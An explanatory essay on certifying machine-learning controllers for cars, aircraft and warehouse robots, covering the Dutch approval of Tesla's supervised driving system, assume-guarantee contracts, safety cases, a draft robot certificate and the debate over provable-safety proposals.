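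Retraining is the most difficult issue. A WP.29 document from 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that updates not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed instead that manufacturers run an "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and change control, so that model updates would not need re-approval.

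The Dutch proposal is practical, since an authority could hardly repeat a full assessment every month. But the certificate would then cover the manufacturer's retraining procedure, and the authority might never examine most of the resulting networks. That may be acceptable where a separate device enforces the important limits. It is much harder to defend for a car whose network both detects pedestrians and determines whether to brake.

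The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules came with a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, which the European Union has begun to lift, starting with automated valet parking. The cap is a crude but checkable limit on exposure. If a system causes one serious crash per 10 million km and each vehicle covers 50,000 km a year, 1,500 vehicles would cause about 7.5 such crashes a year, and 150,000 would cause 750.

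### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the camera-based system whose American version NHTSA is investigating. Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible, so the approval does not fall under the new UN rules for driverless vehicles.

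Its legal basis has two parts. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reports that Tesla documented more than 400 requirements under UN Regulation 171 and exemptions under Article 39. Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. According to the text published by the European Union, such systems are not designed to handle every situation. Requirements that begin "the system shall" must always hold, including in every relevant test. The regulation uses "shall aim to" where a system's designers can't ensure success in all circumstances.

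Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law covers technology that existing rules don't allow. According to European Commission guidance, the manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state and must show that the technology provides at least the level of safety required by the rules it departs from. That authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory while the EU decides whether to extend it. The Dutch approval therefore attests that the technology matches an existing level of safety, and it combines three different kinds of claim.

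| Kind of claim | In the Dutch approval | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural limit | The system may exceed the speed limit by at most 10% | One log of the system driving faster |
| Driver supervision | Sensors check that the driver watches the road and can take the wheel | Drivers who look away without triggering a warning |
| Measured rate | The system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems | Enough crash data from comparable drivers and roads |

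### Why driver supervision carries most of the weight

RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* states that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. If the sensors detect that a driver is inattentive, the car gives a series of warnings, and repeated inattention temporarily locks the system. RDW said this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems".

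An independent laboratory can test part of this claim by putting people in the driver's seat, having them read a newspaper or stare at a phone, and timing the warnings. It is harder to test whether drivers who are watching the road would notice a mistake soon enough to correct it. Drivers in the Autopilot crashes had passed the attention checks, so RDW needs to look for drivers who pass the new checks but still react too late. The crashes don't show that the new monitoring will fail.

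RDW also said that "correct" use of the system contributes to road safety, which makes the driver's behaviour an operating condition. If drivers grow complacent after many uneventful trips, the statement may remain true even as the roads become more dangerous.

### The dispute over the safety statistics

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In the letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC singled out the statement about correct use and raised the concern that the system's functions seemed to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171.

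After the issue reached the Dutch parliament on 16 June, RDW described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, with over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It had also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. RDW checked how Tesla had collected these data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

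RDW's reply centered on a comparison between test vehicles that used the system in Europe and the most recent Tesla models without it. This is much fairer than a comparison with all cars on the road, since new Teslas have better brakes and crash protection than the average car. It is also fairer than relying on American figures, because RDW says the European and American software versions are not comparable. For the same reason, the American crashes in poor visibility are only indirect evidence about the European version.

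But matching the cars doesn't control for differences in drivers or roads. People in a test programme may pay more attention than customers do after a year of ownership. If the test vehicles also drove more on motorways and less in cities, they would have fewer crashes per kilometre even if the system had no effect. Statisticians can adjust for such differences, but RDW's explanation doesn't give the crash rates or describe any adjustments, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. RDW says it is limited in what it can publish because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

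RDW's wording also became more cautious. It described the system as "safer than" other assistance systems in April and "at least as safe as" them in June. The later wording matches what Article 39 requires and is easier to support with limited data.

RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, and assuming that the system was active throughout, the rate of such incidents is below one per 8 million km at 95% confidence. This is useful evidence against a common serious fault, but 24 million km is too little driving to tell us much about deaths, which American drivers cause about once per 148 million km. The result also depends on what RDW counts as relevant, and it covers the system and its drivers together, so it leaves out any dangerous mistakes that drivers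 corrected.

For now, RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. The reports would be most informative if they included how often drivers had to intervene, because interventions are far more common than crashes and would show a bad update much sooner.

### From a 50% speed margin to 10%

In November 2026 the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit fell from 50% to 10%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this lowered the highest permitted speed from 75 to 55 km/h and the car's kinetic energy at that speed by almost half. The change did more to make the approval checkable than any of the published statistics, because anyone with a calibrated speed recorder can test whether the system stays within the margin, and a single violation shows that it doesn't.

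The limit still depends on the car having the correct speed limit. If somebody alters a sign so that the car reads 30 as 80, a 10% margin permits 88 km/h. A stored map that overrules implausible signs would help if it is up to date and the attacker cannot also falsify the car's position data. A fixed top speed would not have this weakness, but it would have to be high enough for motorways, so it would do little to protect people on a residential street.

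The margin changed seven months after the approval. In the summer, the approved system could drive 20 km/h faster in town than it can now.

Other countries can now decide whether to accept the Dutch approval. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, said in June that it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions, which is sensible because driving in the Netherlands gives little experience of months of snow. The approval needs a majority in a committee of the member states to apply throughout the EU. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the committee may vote on 15 December. A vote in favour would extend the permission to roads and weather that the kilometres driven in the Netherlands don't represent.

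### Aviation proposes rules before it hands over control

Aviation regulators have moved more slowly towards learned controllers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and level 3 systems act more independently. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which cover levels 1 and 2. They would not cover a network that flew an aircraft with nobody able to overrule it.

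The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a companion document, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It sets out how developers should specify a learned component, manage its data, train it, and check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. It covers networks that stop learning before they enter service. A certifier who used it would attest that the developer followed a disciplined process, much as under the UN rules for cars.

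This evidence can expose careless work, such as test images that also appear in the training set. It does not limit what the network may command, so run-time assurance would have to do that.

### Machines whose behaviour evolves

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the law that matters most for the warehouse robot. It requires a notified body to assess any safety component, or system built into a machine, that uses machine learning to perform a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

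The wording leaves two ways to avoid the outside assessment. A manufacturer might argue that its network doesn't evolve, because it stops learning before the robot is delivered. A certifier could reply that monthly retraining counts as evolving, even if it happens in the manufacturer's laboratory. The manufacturer could instead give the emergency braking to a conventional laser scanner, as under TR 5469, so that the network performs no safety function. This makes the robot both safer and easier to approve, provided the scanner can stop it in time.

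For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation adds requirements that apply even if the manufacturer assesses its own machine. In addition to the rule about the defined task and movement space, the regulation requires that the machine can always be corrected to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. The limit on movement space is the easiest of these requirements to certify, because the manufacturer can enforce it with a fence, a position sensor and a switch that cuts the power, without knowing anything about the network.

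The regulation is also unusually explicit in requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. This wording isn't limited to network break-ins, so it could cover a printed pattern taped to a rack, a kind of attack that the car standards divide awkwardly between safety and security. But until a harmonised standard specifies which attacks are foreseeable and how to test for them, each notified body will have to decide for itself, and a manufacturer may get different answers from different bodies.

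The EU's AI Act will not fill this gap soon. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves detailed requirements to each sector's own laws. The amendment did much the same for machines, so a manufacturer that plans to sell the warehouse robot in February 2027 needs to satisfy the Machinery Regulation first.

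## How could several guarantees form one certificate?

Several guarantees can form one certificate if each establishes something that another assumes, and if the certificate lists the assumptions that none of them establishes. The logic is simple, but finding every assumption is hard. Researchers also disagree about how much of the physical world such an argument can cover.

### Contracts between components

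In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract under which its guarantee holds if its assumptions hold. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling towards a rack at 1 m/s, and three components must together prevent a collision.

- Scanner: if its window is clean, it overstates distances by at most 0.1 m.
- Brakes: if the floor is dry, they act within 0.25 s and slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second.
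- Monitor: if the scanner and the brakes meet those limits, the robot stops before the rack.

Let C mean that the window is clean and D that the floor is dry. Let S and B be the guarantees of the scanner and the brakes, and N the absence of a collision. The contracts are C ⇒ S, D ⇒ B and (S ∧ B) ⇒ N, which together give

(C ∧ D) ⇒ N.

Engineers can check each contract separately, which is much easier than analysing the whole robot. But no component guarantees C or D, so the conclusion depends on somebody cleaning the window and mopping the floor.

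The monitor brakes when the scanner reads 0.6 m, which allows 0.1 m for the scanner's error, 0.25 m for the delay and 0.25 m for braking. If a wet floor halves the deceleration and the scanner's error is at its maximum, the robot hits the rack at 0.7 m/s. All three contracts still hold, because the brakes' contract covers only dry floors.

The chain of guarantees can also fail when two components each work but interpret a measurement differently. Zheng and colleagues want contracts to specify units and coordinate systems. Suppose the scanner measures from its lens, 0.2 m behind the front bumper, and the monitor treats the reading as the distance from the bumper. Even if the reading is accurate, the robot hits the rack at about 0.6 m/s.

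Sometimes two components rely on each other. For example, robot A avoids a collision at a junction as long as robot B stays on its own side, and B's contract makes the same assumption about A. This apparently circular reasoning is sound for safety properties if each robot's guarantee at one step relies on the other's only up to the previous step. If neither robot has strayed by step k, neither strays at step k + 1, so by induction neither ever does. The argument fails for liveness properties. If each robot's contract is to move once the other has moved, both contracts hold while the two robots wait forever.

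### Recording the argument in a safety case

Some of the guarantees rest on proofs, and others on brake tests or a cleaning log. A safety case, the structured argument that the UN rules require from manufacturers, can combine them all. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, ties that argument to a specific application in a specific environment. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, as Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI*.

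In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that a developer's safety case must address. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that the standard is not a test and prescribes no technology. The third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

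Koopman has illustrated the approach with a safety case for avoiding pedestrians. The vehicle could "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver", as UL Standards & Engagement reports. The word "detected" needs a claim of its own, which becomes clear when the argument is set out as a tree. A version for the warehouse robot might look like this:

- Claim: the robot does not drive into people who stand in its aisle.
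  - Argument: it goes round people it has detected, and stops if it can't.
    - Claim: it detects people in time to stop. Evidence: tests with dummies of different heights and in different clothing.
    - Claim: its brakes stop it in the distance available. Evidence: brake tests with a full load.
    - Claim: the floor is dry. Evidence: none yet.

The last branch is the unsupported assumption from the chain of contracts. A reviewer can find it in the tree within a minute but could easily miss it in a stack of test reports.

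A safety case doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Suppose the top claim needs ten supporting claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, it could be as low as 50%. Zheng and colleagues warn against collapsing proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score, because these kinds of evidence depend on different assumptions. The developer writes the safety case to show that the product is safe, so may not look hard for a missing branch of the argument. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute the case as well as check its references.

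### A draft certificate for the warehouse robot

The five claims below could form one certificate. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Speed cap: the robot never moves faster than 1 m/s, with a total mass of up to 200 kg and on slopes of up to 3%.
2. Separation rule: the robot stops before it touches any obstacle that its scanner has detected at least 1.8 m away, provided the obstacle approaches no faster than 1.6 m/s.
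3. Monitor: whatever the policy commands, the brakes act within 0.25 s of a scanner reading below the permitted distance.
4. Operating conditions: the robot moves only in aisles 1 to 12, with at least 150 lux of light and a load of at most 120 kg.
5. Residual failure rate: when nobody is trying to cause harm, the robot hits a person at more than 0.3 m/s at most once in 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

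| Line | Main assumptions | Evidence | Who checks | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Original wheels, working limiter | Full-speed commands on the steepest slope with a full load | Test laboratory | New wheels, motor drive or limiter software |
| Separation rule | Braking of at least 2 m/s², scanner error of at most 0.1 m | Proof of the stopping distance, brake tests | Notified body for the proof, site technician for the brakes | Worn brakes, a higher speed cap |
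| Monitor | Clean window, obstacles at the scanner's height | Proof or review of the code, tests with deliberate faults | Independent laboratory | A new scanner, mounting or monitor program |
| Operating conditions | Correct position estimate, staff who close wet aisles | Tests at each limit, spill log | Site manager, with unannounced audits | A new layout without a new map |
| Residual failure rate | Future hours that resemble the test hours | 30,000 hours without such a collision | Laboratory with access to the raw logs | A new policy, or one such collision |

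The separation rule's 1.8 m includes the scanner's error, the robot's stopping distance and the 1.2 m that a person walks in the 0.75 s before the robot stops. Several assumptions in the table are guarantees from other lines. The speed cap sets the speed used in this calculation, and the load limit keeps the braking figure valid. The monitor makes the robot brake in time even if the policy doesn't.

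No component guarantees the assumption about people's speed. If somebody runs at the robot at 3 m/s, the robot will still be moving at about 0.6 m/s when they meet. The certificate therefore has to include the limit of 1.6 m/s, and the warehouse operator has to decide whether a rule against running is enough.

The speed cap also affects how much the failure rate matters. Under the warehouse's limit of one serious injury in ten million hours, no more than one collision in 1,000 may cause serious injury. The evidence for that fraction has to come from impact tests, because testing the policy for longer wouldn't establish it.

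The certificate has a gap between its second and fifth lines. Only the failure rate, the weakest line, covers a person who steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead.

### Which lines survive a new model?

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the policy and changes nothing else. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers don't have to verify a whole system again after replacing a component if the new one meets the same contracts and its outputs mean the same thing. The first three lines of the draft certificate require no assumptions about the policy, so they still hold even if the new version drives worse.

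The operating limits on place and load remain valid after retraining, but the minimum of 150 lux presumably came from tests of the old policy in poor light. A retrained policy might need 200 lux, so somebody has to repeat those tests.

The residual failure rate has to be established again for each retrained version. At 30,000 hours per monthly version, five years of retraining would take 1.8 million hours of testing, but twenty robots running day and night would supply fewer than 900,000 in that time.

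Counting how often the monitor intervenes takes less testing. Suppose twenty robots run the new version under supervision for a day, 480 hours in total, and the monitor intervenes five times. At 95% confidence, the true rate is below about one intervention in 46 hours. If the monitor fails to correct one dangerous command in 1,000, the policy's dangerous commands go uncorrected less than once in 46,000 hours, which is well within the certificate's limit.

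This reduces the test from two months to a day, but it also assumes that the monitor handles the new version's mistakes as reliably as the old one's. That might be false if the new policy drives closer to glass doors that the scanner can't detect. The count also leaves out people who step out too late for any monitor to help. How often the robot hits them depends partly on how fast the policy takes corners, so the manufacturer should also repeat the staged tests with dummies.

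Changes to the safeguards have wider effects. A new scanner voids the monitor line, as well as the separation rule and the failure rate, which depend on it. Raising the speed cap to 1.5 m/s increases the distance in the separation rule from 1.8 m to 2.6 m, and the scanner may not detect people reliably that far away. Dividing the certificate into lines would make it easier to identify which modifications a manufacturer has to report to its notified body.

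Evidence can also become outdated when nobody has changed the robot. If the warehouse hires staff on a different shift pattern, the old test hours may no longer represent the traffic. Zheng and colleagues propose "continuous assurance cases", in which data from operation can strengthen or invalidate each claim.

### Proofs against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of argument to AI systems in general. The proposal combines a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems, because testers may miss failures that an adversary later finds.

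The separation rule is a small example of the same approach. Its world model contains a distance, a braking rate and a limit on how fast people move, but it doesn't predict where anyone will step. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, with a model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a proof that holds for all of them.

They also show how to allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

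(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The warehouse robot takes 72,000 steps an hour. If the model errs once in a million steps, the guarantee for a single hour is only 93%. A claim of one failure in 10,000 hours requires an ε of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, showing this from observation takes about 2.2 billion steps, or 30,000 hours, without an error.

That is exactly as long as the test of the policy, so the proof doesn't shorten testing. But the hours now support the model of the scanner, the brakes and the people, which retraining the policy doesn't change. The manufacturer could therefore reuse those hours for the next policy, unless that policy takes the robot into situations where the model is less accurate. Where engineers can use physics to bound the model's error, as with brakes, they may need far fewer hours.

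Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only the code. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect code would leave the other 80%. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. For the threats that worry AI researchers most, such as engineered viruses, he doubts that anyone can build the model or collect the data it needs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that such software can replace work on AI safety.

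Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that the specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), distinguishes accurate models from exact ones. A model can be right that a temperature is below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Verifying a short period can also be enough if a backup controller can always bring the machine to safety, because the verifier then only has to show that the machine will still be recoverable a couple of steps later.

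These replies are convincing for the warehouse robot, because the limits on braking and scanner error are easy to measure and the monitor needs to look only about a second ahead. They are less convincing for harm that depends on people's decisions. Nobody has a comparable limit for what might follow from an order to leave a pallet near a stairwell, or from most chatbot advice. The disagreement is therefore largely about which threats have useful limits of this kind.

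Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one described in the proof. A robot with worn brakes or a substituted part no longer matches its model, however good the proof is. He concludes that such guarantees need continuous physical inspection, which is consistent with the draft certificate's requirement that a technician test the brakes. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), also treats this as an open problem when proofs pass from one organisation to another.

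That document sets out the current plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple founded and Ammann now directs. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would no longer fund specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general models were improving faster than expected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools themselves. The programme also dropped its focus on physical control systems and now starts with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple expected faster results.

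The change postpones the test that would matter most for a robot, though it isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems fail. Ammann still lists "robotics in human environments" as a possible application, and describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one unit. The programme ends in late 2027. Its work on software could help sooner, since the monitor and the speed limiter run code that an attacker might try to alter. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

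### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their components. In her view, accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers specified, because the parts interact in ways nobody considered. Analysts using STPA, her hazard analysis method, therefore examine how each control action could be dangerous in the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine.

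This criticism applies to the draft certificate. Suppose ten robots enter the corridor to a fire exit, and each stops because its scanner detects the robot in front. Together the robots block the exit, even though each one complies with all five lines. An extra line could limit the corridor to one robot at a time, and assume-guarantee reasoning could then show how the fleet satisfies it. But contracts don't help engineers choose which claims to establish, so somebody has to study the whole warehouse, including its evacuation plan, before anyone thinks of adding that line.

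Koopman argues that the automotive definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, sets too low a standard, much as "non-toxic" is a lower standard for food than "edible." In *Embodied AI Safety*, he proposes a broader safety case, in which a system must satisfy many constraints at once instead of minimizing overall risk. For example, a change to the robot might halve the number of injuries but leave all the remaining ones among temporary workers, who don't know its routes. Overall risk would fall, but a limit on the risk to any one group would rule the change out.

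A broad case is harder to check because claims such as "the developer has considered foreseeable abuse" depend on the reviewer's judgement, while "the brakes act within 0.25 s" has a clear test. Koopman said at a conference in June 2026 that "everyone is struggling" with how to design and evaluate such systems (James, 2026).

Camus (2019) ran into the same problem of scope in *Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards*, which examined whether the methods of UnCoVerCPS could fit into existing certification. In that European research project, a car checks its planned path mathematically while it drives. Camus couldn't say in general whether such a car was certifiable, because certification concerns the complete system and the project hadn't dealt with sensors or actuators. He thought perception was probably the weakest part. He also warned that it was uncertain how long some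 checks would take, and that many engineers find it easier to describe how a system works than to write down the requirements it must meet.

He recommended a division like the Simplex architecture, in which the verified methods handle only the safety functions. A verifier that runs in the car is then part of the car's software, so it needs the same assurance as the rest. The standards have since moved towards a combined argument. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and SOTIF as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and complements them with the newer UL 4600 and ISO 5083.
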